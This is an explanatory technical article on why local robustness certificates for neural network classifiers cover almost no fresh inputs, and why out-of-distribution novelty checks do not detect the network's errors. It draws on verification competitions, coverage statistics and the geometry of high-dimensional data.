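# Familiar inputs outside every certified region of a neural network

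## What does a local certificate cover, and what does a novelty check test?

Neural network verification means proving mathematical statements about trained neural networks. The network is usually a classifier, which takes in a list of numbers (such as the pixels of a photograph or the readings of a sensor) and returns one label from a fixed list. Most of the proofs are local, meaning they show that the label stays the same in a small region around one input but don't cover the rest of the input space. Out-of-distribution detection is a separate line of work, in which a test compares each new input with the training data while the network is in use and rejects inputs that look unfamiliar.

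Builders of safety-critical systems want both local certificates and a novelty check. Even together, these don't guarantee the network's behavior on every input the check accepts, because an ordinary input can pass the check and still lie outside every certified region.

### The local robustness property

A classifier is a function $f$ that turns an input $x$, a list of $n$ numbers, into $m$ scores, one for each label. Its label for $x$ is the one with the highest score, $\arg\max f(x)$. For MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits used in much of this research, $n$ is 784 (28 by 28 pixels, each a grey level between 0 and 1) and $m$ is 10.

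Defining a region around $x$ requires a distance, and two are in common use. The L∞ distance between two inputs is the largest change in any single coordinate. The L2 distance is the straight-line distance, the square root of the sum of the squared changes. The two can differ greatly. Brightening every pixel of a 784-pixel digit by 0.1 gives an L∞ distance of 0.1 but an L2 distance of 0.1 × √784, or 2.8. Turning one pixel from black to white gives a distance of 1 under both. The inputs within L∞ distance ε of $x$ form a box, and the inputs within L2 distance ε form a ball.

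Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017), in *Reluplex*, call a network locally robust at $x$ if every input in the box gets the label of $x$:

$$\|x' - x\|_\infty \le \varepsilon \;\Rightarrow\; \arg\max f(x') = \arg\max f(x) \quad \text{for every } x'.$$

A proof of this statement for one $x$ and one ε is a local robustness certificate, and ε is its radius. The proof is hard to get because it must cover every input within that radius. A small colour image of 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072 values, and even a radius of a single brightness step allows each value to stay the same, rise by one or fall by one. That makes up to 3^3072 images, far too many to try.

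The definition does not refer to training data. The centre $x$ can be a digit, a photograph of a dog or pure static, and the question applies equally to each.

### How a verifier settles it

A verifier is a program that takes the network, the centre and the radius and tries to decide whether the property holds. If the score of the centre's label minus the score of each other label has a lower bound above zero throughout the region, then no input in the region can get a different label, as *Faster Verified Explanations for Neural Networks* (2025) explains.

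One way to find out is exact search. Most of these networks consist of ReLU units, which pass a positive number on unchanged (the unit is "on") and replace a negative one with 0 (the unit is "off"). If we knew which units were on, the network would reduce to linear arithmetic and the question would be easy. So the verifier goes through the possible combinations of on and off units. With $N$ units there may be $2^N$ combinations, and Katz and colleagues prove that the general problem is NP-complete, so nobody expects an algorithm that is fast on every instance. In practice, the search often needs fewer cases. On a family of aircraft collision-avoidance networks with 300 units each, their method rarely had to guess the states of most units. For each property they tested, the deepest nesting of guesses averaged 69 or less.

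The other way is to pass bounds through the layers. The verifier starts from the range of each input coordinate, works out a range for each unit in the first layer, then for the second, and so on to the scores. This is quick, but the bounds can be loose. For example, a toy network might have one input $x$ between −1 and 1, two units that compute max(0, x) and max(0, −x), and an output that adds them. Each unit ranges from 0 to 1, so the bounds put the output between 0 and 2. The output is actually |x|, which never exceeds 1, but the calculation doesn't account for the fact that the two units are never on together. Splitting the problem into x ≥ 0 and x ≤ 0 gives an upper bound of 1 in each half. The strongest current tools combine the two methods in this way, which is called branch and bound. *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds* (Le and Cao, 2026) reports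 that one of these tools, α,β-CROWN, won the field's annual competition every year from 2021 to 2025. It also won the 2026 competition.

The report on that edition, Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, sets out what a run can return:

- **Proved.** No input in the region gets another label.
- **Refuted.** The verifier has found a specific input in the region with another label, and anyone can confirm it by running the network on that input.
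- **Timed out, or unknown.** The time ran out or the bounds were too loose. The region may be entirely stable, or it may not.

The competition gives 10 points for either definite answer, nothing for a timeout, and takes away 150 for a wrong verdict. (Papers tend to write UNSAT for "proved" and SAT for "refuted", which is confusing at first. The verifier searches for a violation, so an unsatisfiable search is the good outcome.)

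Repeating the query with different values of ε gives lower and upper bounds on the largest radius that holds. Katz and colleagues tested five points on a collision-avoidance network. At one, they proved stability for 0.025 and found a counterexample for 0.05, so the limit lies between the two. Proof time rises steeply with the radius. At another point, the proof took six seconds for 0.01 and about four hours for 0.1. *Incremental Neural Network Verification via Learned Conflicts* (2026) uses the same method on 1,000 MNIST test images, with a precision of 0.001. Because some queries time out, a certified radius is generally only a lower bound on the largest radius at which the network is stable.

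The usual formulation of a certificate, for instance in *No Soundness in the Real World* (2025), concerns a theoretical network that computes with exact real numbers, whereas a network running on a chip rounds them. Le and Cao cite a benchmark aimed at rounding errors on which 3% of the tools' verdicts were wrong. Rounding is a real problem for inputs inside a certified region, but the trouble with novelty checks concerns inputs outside all certified regions.

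### Stability and correctness

A local certificate proves that a network's label is stable, meaning that it does not change within a region around an input. It does not prove that the label is correct, because it compares the network's outputs only with each other. For example, if the network classifies a sloppy 7 as a 1 by a wide margin, a verifier can prove that it also classifies everything nearby as a 1.

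*On the Hardness of Robust Classification* (Gourdeau, Kanade and colleagues, 2019) defines two senses in which a classifier $h$ can be right at a point $x$, where $c$ is the true labelling. It is right in the "constant in the ball" sense if $h(z) = c(x)$ for every $z$ in the region around $x$, so that all the neighbours get the true label of $x$. It is right in the "exact in the ball" sense if $h(z) = c(z)$ for every $z$ in the region, so that each neighbour gets its own true label. Checking the first requires knowing the true label only at $x$, while checking the second requires the true labels of all points in the region, which in practice nobody has.

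Gourdeau and colleagues show a classifier that passes the constant test at every data point but mislabels some perturbed inputs. They also show a perfect classifier that fails the test. Suppose the inputs are strings of zeros and ones, and the true label is whether a chosen set of positions holds an odd number of ones. Flipping any bit in that set changes the true label, so a classifier that is always right is unstable at every point, and stability is the wrong requirement for this task.

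A certificate around a labelled training point proves that the network assigns the same label to every input within ε of that point. The network is therefore correct throughout the region if it is correct at the centre and the true label does not change within ε. We can check the first condition against the label a person gave the training point, but the second is an assumption about the world. I doubt many people would object to that assumption for handwritten digits and a change of 0.01 in each pixel.

 

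The assumption becomes less reliable as the classes get closer together. *When are Local Queries Useful for Robust Learning?* (2022) recommends the constant notion when a strong margin (a clear gap) separates the classes, and the exact notion when much of the data lies close to the boundary.

A certificate around an unlabelled input still proves that the network predicts the same label throughout the region. But nobody has checked that this label is correct for the input itself, so the certificate doesn't show that it is correct elsewhere in the region.

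### Why the regions sit around test points

Ideally, a proof would show that the network behaves well on all reasonable inputs. Sometimes a person can specify that set directly, without reference to any data point. The collision-avoidance networks take five inputs, all distances, angles or speeds, so Katz and colleagues could state regions in plain terms, such as every situation in which the other aircraft is far away and much slower.

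This fails almost at once with images. In *Verification of Non-Linear Specifications for Neural Networks*, Qin, Dvijotham and colleagues (2019) write that one would ideally verify the property for all "reasonable" inputs, but they have no definition of a reasonable input to a model that reads handwritten digits. They settle for the weaker goal of verifying the property in L∞ boxes around the test points, because test points are valid samples and inputs close to them should be reasonable too.

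That seems right, but it shows only that the boxes contain reasonable inputs. Covering the domain would require every reasonable input to lie in some box, and neither Qin and colleagues nor anyone after them claims that. Six years later, Tzour-Shaday and Drachsler-Cohen (2025) take the same approach in *Mini-Batch Robustness Verification of Deep Neural Networks*. They note that the set of relevant regions has no formal characterisation, so designers estimate it from a test set, with no guarantee for the regions around unseen inputs. They defend the practice for a more modest use, comparing the robustness of networks.

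The standard benchmarks do the same. In *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025) describe one that takes 100 random test images from CIFAR-100, a collection of small colour photographs in 100 classes, and allows 100 seconds for each. Its designers then made the benchmark harder by removing the images that a simple bounding method could already verify. This suits a contest between verifiers, but it makes the sample even less representative of the inputs a network will receive.

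### What a novelty check measures

A novelty check needs much less machinery. It computes a score for the new input and compares the score with a threshold. About the simplest score is the distance to the nearest training input,

$$s(x) = \min_i \|x - x_i\|_\infty,$$

where the $x_i$ are the training inputs. The input passes if $s(x) \le \tau$. To choose the threshold τ, the builder takes ordinary inputs that played no part in training, computes their scores, and sets τ so that, say, 95% of them pass. Other detectors use other scores, such as the network's own highest probability or a distance in one of its hidden layers, but a score and a threshold remain the core of the method.

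With the nearest-neighbour score, the novelty check doesn't run the network, so its results would stay the same if the network were replaced with a different one trained on the same data. The check measures how near the input lies to familiar data, and the threshold reflects how often ordinary inputs lie that near.

An input passes the novelty check if it lies within τ of a training point, and it is covered by a certificate if it lies within ε of a certified training point. If every training point were certified out to radius τ, any input that passed the check would lie in a certified region. But τ depends on how far apart ordinary inputs lie, while ε depends on the network and on how much a verifier can prove in the time available, so there is no reason for τ and ε to match.

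### Two clusters and a few boxes

Suppose each input is a pair of numbers and the training data form two clusters, class A around (3, 3) and class B around (7, 7). Class A has five training points at (2.4, 3.1), (3.5, 2.6), (2.8, 3.9), (3.6, 3.5) and (2.5, 2.3). A verifier has proved a radius of 0.2 around each, which gives five boxes with sides of 0.4. Each point's nearest neighbour is 0.8 or 0.9 away, so 0.9 is a plausible threshold for the novelty check.

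The network now receives the input (3.0, 3.1), which is almost exactly the average of the five points and so very typical of class A. Its score is 0.5, its distance from (3.5, 2.6), and it easily passes the novelty check. But each box extends only 0.2 from its centre, so the input lies outside all five. It is an uncovered input, meaning that it lies in no certified region computed before deployment.

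The network may still label the new point correctly. One network could divide the plane with a straight line halfway between the clusters and label the point A. A second could be identical except for a small patch around (3.0, 3.1), 0.2 across, where the label is B. All five certificates would be true of both networks, and the novelty score would be 0.5 for both. The certificates and the novelty check together therefore cannot determine which label the point gets or whether that label is right. How likely a real network is to contain such a patch is an empirical question.

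Real images are much further apart than the points in this drawing. Tzour-Shaday and Drachsler-Cohen measured the L∞ distance from each MNIST test image to the closest other test image, and the smallest distance was 0.33. Certified radii are typically far smaller; Le and Cao used radii from 0.006 to 0.008 on MNIST. If a nearest-neighbour check used those test images as its reference set, its threshold would have to be at least 0.33 for any of them to pass based on its distance to another image.

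## How many fresh inputs fall inside regions certified in advance, and why so few?

All five certified boxes in the two-cluster drawing missed the new point, but a drawing gives no idea how often real inputs miss. Coverage measures this. It is the probability that a fresh in-distribution input, meaning one drawn from the same source as the training data, falls inside some certified region computed before deployment. If $R_1, \dots, R_m$ are the certified regions and $X$ is a fresh input, then

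$$\text{coverage} = P(X \in R_1 \cup \dots \cup R_m).$$

For handwritten digits, certified boxes around the training images contain almost no fresh images. For some tasks with only a few input numbers, certified regions can contain nearly every fresh input. The difference comes mostly from how far apart ordinary inputs lie and how many dimensions they vary in.

### Estimating coverage from fresh inputs

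One can estimate coverage by drawing $N$ inputs that played no part in building the regions and calculating the share that fall inside at least one region. If 50 of 10,000 inputs do, coverage is about 0.5%, give or take 0.14 percentage points.

Measuring coverage, the share of fresh inputs that fall inside certified regions, takes little compute when the regions are boxes or balls. Checking whether an input lies in one only requires computing a distance, with no verifier or labels. We can also bound coverage from above without certificates. Suppose nobody can prove a radius above 0.05 around any training input. Then any fresh input more than 0.05 from every training input is uncovered, so coverage is at most the share of fresh inputs within 0.05 of a training input.

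Often there are no hits. That doesn't show that coverage is exactly zero, but it does limit how large coverage can be. If the true coverage is $p$, the chance of missing $N$ times in a row is $(1-p)^N$. Values of $p$ that make this chance smaller than 5% are hard to believe, which leaves

$$(1-p)^N \ge 0.05 \quad\Longrightarrow\quad p \le 1 - 0.05^{1/N} \approx \frac{3}{N}.$$

If none of n fresh inputs falls inside a certified region, the 95% upper confidence limit on the share of inputs that certified regions cover is about 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three (the 3 is −ln 0.05, or 2.996). With no hits in 10,000 fresh inputs, the limit is about 0.03%. Lowering it to one in a million would take three million fresh inputs, again with no hits.

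The rule assumes that the draws are independent and come from the same source as the system's inputs in use. Ten thousand consecutive frames of one video amount to far fewer than ten thousand independent draws. If the test set contains near copies of training inputs, the estimate is too high unless such copies also occur in use. *The Pros and Cons of Adversarial Robustness* (2023) raises the same concern about sampling-based robustness claims in general, which hold only if the assumed input distribution matches the inputs that can occur.

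High coverage also means little unless the property proved in the regions is useful. *AutoSpec* (2024), a method for automatically generating specifications, pairs each input region with a range of allowed outputs. Its scoring counts a data point that lies in no region as a false negative, so the share of false negatives is one minus the estimated coverage. But it also warns that any network satisfies a specification with an infinite output range. A single region covering the whole input space, with such a range, would have 100% coverage but show nothing useful about the network.

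### Volume coverage

Some researchers instead measure volume coverage, the share of a set's volume that certified regions fill, regardless of how likely the inputs there are. They estimate it the same way, except that they sample points uniformly from the set rather than from the data source.

Wei and Liu (2021), in *Online Verification of Deep Neural Networks under Domain Shift or Network Updates*, call the share of inputs that fall inside certified regions the "coverage rate". Their main test uses a network that predicts human motion from a person's last three velocities, each with three components, so it has nine inputs. They define the input set by hand, requiring every velocity component to stay below 1 in size and change by less than 0.1 between steps. The verifier splits this set into 250 pieces and tries to prove, for each piece, that the predicted velocities and accelerations stay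 within reasonable limits. Wei and Liu then draw random points from the set and count those that land in a proved piece. The rate was between 93% and 100% across their experiments.

The rate can get that high because the pieces come from cutting up the set, so they leave no gaps between them, as balls around data points do from the start. The only parts of the set left out are the pieces that the verifier couldn't settle.

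Even if certified regions fill 99.9% of the volume, they may cover a smaller share of real movements, because people make some movements more often than others and the missing 0.1% could contain a very common one. Certified regions can also cover all real inputs while filling very little of the volume. Suppose the set is a cube with side 1 in ten dimensions, but every real input falls in one corner of it with side 0.2. A single box of radius 0.1 would then cover them all while filling about one ten-millionth of the cube.

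### The evidence from handwritten digits

The most direct evidence about images comes from Geng, Le and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Reliable Neural Specifications*. They computed the distance between every two MNIST images with the same label. In each of the ten classes, even the closest pair had an L∞ distance well above 0.05, which they give as the largest radius used in the 2021 edition of the verification competition. They conclude that certified neighbourhoods of the training images cover 0% of the test images. (They set this against 84% for a region defined by an activation pattern, a list of neurons required to be on and neurons required to be off, though the 84% refers only to test images of the digit 1.)

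The 0% is inferred from distances. Geng and colleagues don't report certifying a box around each training image and counting the test images inside. The inference is still sound for boxes of that size, because a test image more than 0.05 from every training image lies outside all of them, certified or not.

Distances between images with the same label don't rule out a test image of a 4 lying so close to a training image of a 9 that it falls inside the 9's box. This is unlikely, since the smallest distance Tzour-Shaday and Drachsler-Cohen found between any two test images was 0.33. By the rule of three, the 0% coverage of MNIST's 10,000 test images means that coverage of new digits from the same source is below about 0.03%.

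These results depend on the radius of 0.05 that the competition asked the verifiers to prove. An example from Geng and colleagues suggests that weak tools aren't the main obstacle to proving a much larger one. They take a test image of a 1 and find the training image closest to it. The network classifies another image, at a distance of only 0.2 from that training image, as an 8. The test image is further away than this counterexample. A certified box can't contain a counterexample, so the radius around this training image must be less than 0.2, and the box can't reach the test image. Even a perfect verifier with unlimited time would have the same limit, because the network changes its label there.

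This example covers only one image and one network. Another training image might have a larger stable box, but it would be further from the test image, so its box would need to be larger still to reach it. A different network might also be stable over longer distances. *Adversarial Training with Voronoi Constraints* (Khoury and Hadfield-Menell, 2019) describes an MNIST network that still classified 76.3% of the test images correctly under L∞ attacks of up to 0.4, which is larger than the smallest distance between test images. A stronger attack might succeed, so this result is weaker than a proof, but it suggests that radii on MNIST could be several times 0.05.

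For at least nine of the ten digits, every certified L∞ radius must be below 0.5, whatever the network or verifier. An image in which every pixel is mid-grey (0.5) is within L∞ distance 0.5 of every possible image, so if a 3 and a 7 both had certificates of radius 0.5, the network would have to label the grey image both 3 and 7. To fall inside a certified region, a fresh image of one of those nine digits would therefore need a training image that matches it to within 0.5 at every one of the 784 pixels. Moving a pen stroke sideways by a pixel or two can turn a white pixel black, which is a change of 1.

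In any dataset, two certified boxes with different labels cannot overlap. If all the boxes have the same radius, that radius must therefore be less than half the distance between the closest two centres with different labels. The boxes can then cover all fresh inputs only if each fresh input is closer than half that distance to some training input.

### Radii in more recent benchmarks

The radii for photographs are smaller. Geng and colleagues give 0.012 as the verifiable radius for a small network on CIFAR-10, a collection of colour photographs in ten classes. Kaulen and colleagues and Ladner and colleagues report that a benchmark of vision transformers on CIFAR-10 used a radius of 1/255, or about 0.004, in both the 2025 and 2026 competitions. These networks differ too much for the numbers to show a trend, and the numbers don't show the largest radius used in either competition.

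A radius of 1/255 is one brightness step. A new photograph falls inside a box of that radius only if each of its 3,072 colour values is within one step of the certified photograph's. Two photographs of the same parked car, taken a second apart, would probably differ by more than that in at least one value because of sensor noise alone.

Some benchmarks allow much larger changes, but only to a few input values at a time. Kaulen and colleagues describe one from Collins Aerospace, in which networks estimate the remaining life of a mechanical component from several hundred sensor readings. The robustness properties let between 2 and 16 of these readings vary, by 5% to 40%, while all the others stay fixed. Such a region has zero volume because of the fixed readings, and a fresh set of readings would fall inside it only by repeating hundreds of values exactly.

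### Why more training data doesn't fill the gaps

Distances explain why one test image misses one box. Khoury and Hadfield-Menell (2018), in *On the Geometry of Adversarial Examples*, calculate how many training points it would take to leave no room between the boxes.

They assume that data lies on a sheet (a manifold) of dimension $k$ inside a space of much higher dimension $d$. If you photograph a cup on a turntable and hold everything else still, each photograph has thousands of pixel values, but the angle alone determines them all, so the photographs form a one-dimensional curve in the space of all images. Handwriting varies in slant, thickness, size and many other ways, so its $k$ is larger than 1, though presumably far below its $d$ of 784.

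Take a simple case with $k = 10$. The sheet is a flat cube with side 1, and inputs are spread evenly over it. Suppose 60,000 training points, as many as MNIST has, each have a certificate with an L2 radius of 0.1. A ten-dimensional ball of radius $r$ has volume $\pi^5 r^{10}/120$, so each certificate fills

$$\frac{\pi^5}{120} \times 0.1^{10} \approx 2.55 \times 10^{-10}$$

of the cube. Even if no two balls overlapped, 60,000 of them would fill at most 0.0015% of it. Covering the whole cube would take at least 1/(2.55 × 10⁻¹⁰) balls, or 3.9 billion. The real number is higher because balls can't fit together without overlapping. A regular grid of the kind Khoury and Hadfield-Menell describe, with the spacing just small enough to leave no gaps, would need nearly a trillion.

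The same arithmetic in other dimensions shows how suddenly the problem appears:

| Dimension of the data | Fewest balls of radius 0.1 that could cover the cube | Most that 60,000 balls could cover |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 32 | 100% |
| 5 | 19,000 | 100% |
| 6 | 194,000 | 31% |
| 7 | 2.1 million | 2.8% |
| 10 | 3.9 billion | 0.0015% |

(The 100% entries mean only that the count of volumes sets no lower limit. In five dimensions, 60,000 randomly placed balls would cover roughly 96% of the points well inside the cube.)

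Coverage is better with L∞ boxes. A box of radius 0.1 has side 0.2, so if the cube lines up with the coordinate axes, 5¹⁰ boxes (about 9.8 million) cover it completely. But 60,000 boxes still cover only 0.6% of it.

Doubling the number of training points at most doubles the coverage. Increasing the radius has a much stronger effect because a ball's volume grows as the radius to the power $k$. In ten dimensions, doubling the radius multiplies each ball's volume by 1,024, which raises the limit on coverage for 60,000 balls from 0.0015% to 1.6%.

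### Perturbed data and the tube around the sheet

So far the inputs have been clean, meaning they lie exactly on the sheet. A real input usually lies slightly off it because of sensor noise or tampering. Khoury and Hadfield-Menell therefore also consider the tube around the sheet, which contains every point within distance ε of it. The tube has the full dimension $d$ of the surrounding space even though the sheet does not.

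Their Theorem 5 limits how much of this tube the balls around the training points can fill. Write $M$ for the sheet, $M^\varepsilon$ for the tube, $n$ for the number of training points, and $X^\varepsilon$ for all the balls of radius ε around them together. Then

$$\frac{\operatorname{vol} X^\varepsilon}{\operatorname{vol} M^\varepsilon} \;\le\; \frac{n\,V_d\,\varepsilon^k}{V_{d-k}\,\operatorname{vol}_k M}, \qquad V_j = \frac{\pi^{j/2}}{\Gamma(j/2+1)},$$

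where $V_j$ is the volume of a $j$-dimensional ball of radius 1, $\operatorname{vol}_k M$ is the sheet's own $k$-dimensional volume, and Γ is the gamma function, which extends the factorial to numbers that aren't whole. For large $d-k$, the right-hand side shrinks roughly like $(2\pi/(d-k))^{k/2}$. With a fixed number of training points on a fixed sheet, the share goes to zero as the surrounding space gains dimensions.

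The theorem uses L2 distance and requires the sheet to have finite volume. It also requires the radius ε to be no larger than the distance from the sheet to its medial axis, which is roughly the set of points that have two or more nearest points on the sheet. For a circle, the medial axis is the centre. A sheet that curves sharply, or folds back close to itself, therefore allows only a thin tube.

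The proof compares two volumes. The balls together have at most $n$ times the volume of one ball, which they would reach if none overlapped. For the tube, attach to each point of the sheet a small ball of dimension $d-k$ that extends only in the directions perpendicular to the sheet. These perpendicular balls don't run into each other as long as the tube stays clear of the medial axis, so the tube's volume is at least their volume multiplied by the volume of the sheet. Dividing the first volume by the second gives the formula. (On saddle-shaped sheets the tube can be slightly smaller than this count, so the inequality strictly needs a correction there. Flat sheets are unaffected.)

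Now put the ten-dimensional cube into the 784-dimensional space of MNIST images. To be generous, replace the 60,000 balls with the full grid that leaves no gaps on the cube. The share of the tube that the grid of balls fills is then at most

$$\frac{\pi^{5}\,\Gamma(388)}{\Gamma(393)} \left(\frac{\sqrt{10}}{2}\right)^{10} = \frac{306 \times 97.7}{388 \times 389 \times 390 \times 391 \times 392} \approx 3.3 \times 10^{-9}.$$

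Every clean input lies in a certified ball, but the balls fill only about 3 billionths of the tube. This share does not depend on the radius, so a finer grid with smaller balls would fill no more of a correspondingly thinner tube. With only the original 60,000 balls of radius 0.1, the share is about 2 in 10¹⁶. Khoury and Hadfield-Menell's Theorem 6 gives a lower bound on the number of balls needed to cover the tube. For a radius of 0.1, their argument gives at least 3 × 10²⁰, compared with a minimum of 3.9 billion for the cube itself.

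These volumes are far too small to find by sampling. Ten thousand random points from the tube would almost certainly produce no hits. The rule of three would then put the share below 0.03%, which is correct but about 100,000 times the actual value.

The share is so low because the balls are narrow at the heights where nearly all of the tube's volume lies. Suppose a point is at height $h$ above the sheet, and the nearest ball's centre is a distance $a$ away along the sheet. By Pythagoras' theorem, the distance between them is $\sqrt{a^2 + h^2}$, so the point is inside the ball only if $a^2 + h^2 \le \varepsilon^2$. In high dimensions, nearly all of the tube's volume is close to its outer surface. With 774 perpendicular directions, more than 99.9% of it is at heights above 0.99ε. At a height of 0.99ε, a ball reaches only about 0.14ε along the sheet. A grid of balls that completely covers the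 sheet therefore leaves large gaps near the tube's outer surface.

Ordinary noise is enough to move an image that far from the sheet. If each of the 784 pixels changes by about one brightness step, the image moves an L2 distance of roughly √784/255, or 0.11, which puts it outside the ball of radius 0.1 around the clean image. Nearly all of this change is perpendicular to the sheet, because 774 of the 784 directions are.

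The figure of 3 billionths doesn't apply to L∞ boxes, which are what most verifiers certify. L∞ distance takes the larger of the sideways and perpendicular changes instead of adding their squares. If the flat cube lines up with the coordinate axes, boxes that cover it also cover every point of the L∞ tube directly above or below it, so adding dimensions doesn't reduce the fraction of that part of the tube they cover. Sheets of real images don't line up with the pixel axes (slanting a digit changes many pixels together), and the theorem doesn't establish how much of the tube boxes would fill then. The calculation for clean data is the safer guide to certificates in practice.

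### Volume, probability and error

To turn either calculation into a probability, we need to know how likely the different inputs are. For the flat cube, 0.0015% is also a limit on coverage only because we assumed that inputs are spread evenly. Real data tends to cluster, and training points cluster in the same places, so coverage can be much higher than the volume suggests. For the tube, most of the volume is near the outer edge, but inputs with very little noise stay near the sheet, where the balls are widest.

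A network can make few mistakes even when the balls around its training points cover little of the volume. Khoury and Hadfield-Menell showed this in 2019 with data on two parallel flat squares, one for each class, and training points on a regular grid. They trained networks to give the right label throughout the balls around those points, and varied the number of extra dimensions around the squares. By Theorem 5, balls of radius 1 fill at most about 30% of the tube with 10 extra dimensions and at most 0.7% with 500. The networks' robustness score, which averages accuracy over attacks of increasing size, fell only from 0.94 to 0.87. The networks became easier to fool, but they were still right far more often than the share of the tube inside the balls would suggest.

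### When coverage is high

Coverage is complete when every input that can occur lies within the certified radius of some certified point. Khoury and Hadfield-Menell call such a set of points a δ-cover, where δ is the largest distance from any input to its nearest point in the set. All clean inputs are covered once the certified radius is at least δ. The number of points needed depends on the dimension of the data, not the number of pixels. A camera that always photographs the same part on the same conveyor belt could produce data with only two or three real degrees of freedom, and a few thousand certified images might then cover much of that data if the noise is small compared with the radius.

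Many of the networks in the verification competition have few inputs. Besides the five-input collision-avoidance networks, Ladner and colleagues list several controllers with two to six inputs. Data can cover input spaces this small densely, and a verifier can divide them up completely, as Wei and Liu did with their nine-dimensional set.

The number of inputs can sometimes be reduced. In one competition benchmark, a network steers a taxiing aircraft using camera images. The benchmark joins this controller to a second network that generates the images, so the combined network has a manageable four inputs: the aircraft's sideways position, its heading error, and two numbers that represent variation in the surroundings. However, the resulting proofs apply only to images the generator can produce, and a real camera image may not be one of them.

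Coverage also rises when inputs repeat. If a machine has a limited number of settings and reports them exactly, most of its inputs will be exact copies of earlier ones, and any certificate with a positive radius covers copies of the input at its centre. It also covers near copies within that radius. In Wei and Liu's image test, a picture dims by 1/256 per time step, and the verifier tries to prove that the network is stable within an L∞ distance of 2/256. A successful proof for one frame also covers the next two. But the network often wasn't stable over that distance, and Wei and Liu report that their verifier easily found violations in parts of the region.

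## What does passing a novelty check say about an uncovered input?

Certified regions computed before deployment contain almost no new images, so a system that accepted only covered images would reject nearly all of its inputs. The system could instead accept uncovered inputs that pass the novelty check, but this is reasonable only if the network is usually right about familiar inputs, and the check doesn't measure whether it is.

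### Four cases

An input can be familiar or novel, and either kind can lie inside a certified region or outside all of them. The two-cluster drawing, which uses a certified radius of 0.2 and a novelty threshold of 0.9, shows all four combinations. Suppose the network assigns the label A to a point when its coordinates add up to less than 10.

| Input | In the drawing | For a traffic-sign reader | What the system may conclude |
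|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar, certified | (2.5, 3.0), which is 0.1 from a training point | A near copy of a training photograph | The label matches the training point's. It is correct if that label is correct and the true class doesn't change within the radius. |
| Familiar, uncovered | (3.0, 3.1) | A new photograph of an ordinary stop sign | No proof applies. The only evidence is the network's accuracy on similar inputs. |
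| Novel, uncovered | (0, 9) | A photograph of a dog | Neither a proof nor the test accuracy applies, so the system should use its fallback. |
| Novel, certified | (−20, −20), at the centre of a certified box of radius 24 | Static that the network stably labels "stop" | The label is stable but may be meaningless, so the system should use its fallback. |

An input inside one of the five training boxes can't be novel, because any point within 0.2 of a training point is also within 0.9 of it. A novel input can still be certified if someone certifies a region elsewhere, for example around that input.

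Nobody has proved anything about an uncovered input, but its label may still be correct. In *Understanding ReLU Network Robustness Through Test Set Certification Performance*, Franco, Lorenz and colleagues (2024) trained a small network that labels 98.8% of the MNIST test images correctly, yet boxes of radius 0.05 around the training images would contain practically none of those images. An input may be uncovered because nobody ran a verifier near it, because the verifier timed out, or because the network gives a nearby input a different label. Only the last is evidence of a problem, and even then the counterexample is a different input.

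### Inputs outside the model's scope

Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022), in *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*, distinguish two goals for a runtime monitor, a program that accepts or rejects each of the network's predictions. Out-of-distribution detection looks for inputs that don't come from the source of the training data. Out-of-model-scope detection looks for inputs that the network gets wrong. If $c$ is the true labelling, the scope of a network $f$ is

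$$D_f = \{x : \arg\max f(x) = c(x)\},$$

and every input outside this set is out of model scope. Two networks trained on the same data share a training distribution but will generally have different scopes.

A network can classify unfamiliar inputs correctly. Guérin and colleagues brightened the CIFAR-10 test images, and a network's accuracy fell from 93.7% on the originals to 80.4% at a brightness factor of 2, 55.2% at 3 and 37.9% at 4. There is no obvious point at which the images become out-of-distribution. A monitor that rejected every image at factor 2 would discard about four correct answers for every error it caught.

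A network can also be wrong about familiar inputs. One network misclassified 127 of the 50,000 images it was trained on. A training image is at distance zero from the training data, so all 127 would pass a nearest-neighbour check with the best possible score.

Guérin and colleagues simulated a perfect novelty detector, using the known origin of each image, to measure how many of a network's errors it would miss. They paired each of three familiar datasets (CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and SVHN, which contains house numbers) with nine unfamiliar ones. Three of the nine contained new classes, three contained brightened, blurred or pixelated images, and three contained adversarial images, which are altered slightly to make the network fail. With two network architectures, this gave 54 scenarios. Even when the unfamiliar images showed new classes, where every prediction is necessarily an error, the perfect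 detector typically missed more than 7% of all errors. It missed a larger share with the other two kinds of unfamiliar images.

The 7% is low partly because these tests contain so many novel images. Suppose a share $q$ of inputs is novel and the network mislabels a share $e$ of the familiar ones. A perfect novelty detector then misses this share of the errors:

$$\frac{(1-q)\,e}{(1-q)\,e + q}.$$

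The CIFAR-10 network misclassifies 6.3% of familiar inputs. If every novel input also counts as an error, familiar inputs account for about 6% of all errors when half the inputs are novel, but 86% when one in a hundred is. A perfect novelty detector catches none of these errors on familiar inputs, because it accepts every familiar input.

### Choosing a monitor

Guérin and colleagues compared six real monitors on novelty detection and error detection to see whether the best monitor for one task is also the best for the other. Two used the network's hidden features: one measured their distance from the training features, and the other, Outside-the-Box, checked whether they fell inside boxes drawn around the training features. The other four used the network's output scores. The researchers tested each of the 15 pairs for a consistent difference across the 54 scenarios, with a significance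 threshold of p < 0.05.

The two tasks gave different rankings. Outside-the-Box clearly caught the largest share of errors, but it didn't stand out at catching unfamiliar images. Someone choosing a method by its novelty results would have overlooked the one that missed the fewest errors. Building its boxes without the misclassified training images raised the average share of errors it caught from 75% to 77%, while the share of its rejections that were real errors stayed at about 68%.

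More recent work supports this. *Adaptive Confidence Regularization for Multimodal Failure Detection* (2026) cites three studies in which methods tuned for novelty detection did poorly at detecting failures. In *From Misclassifications to Outliers*, Li, Sha and colleagues (2026) trained the same network on CIFAR-100 in two ways. The training method that made the network better at recognising MNIST digits as novel also made its confidence a worse guide to its errors on CIFAR-100. They recommend separate scores and thresholds for novelty and likely errors.

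An error detector still needs a threshold, and choosing one is hard when nobody knows what will go wrong. Dang, Delmas and colleagues (2024), in *Can we Defend Against the Unknown?*, tuned thresholds for 24 monitors against nine kinds of threat. The thresholds worked best when the tuning data included the threat the monitor would later face. Adding a mixture of other threats didn't make up for leaving that one out. Published results that rely on knowing the threat in advance may therefore overstate how well a monitor will work in use.

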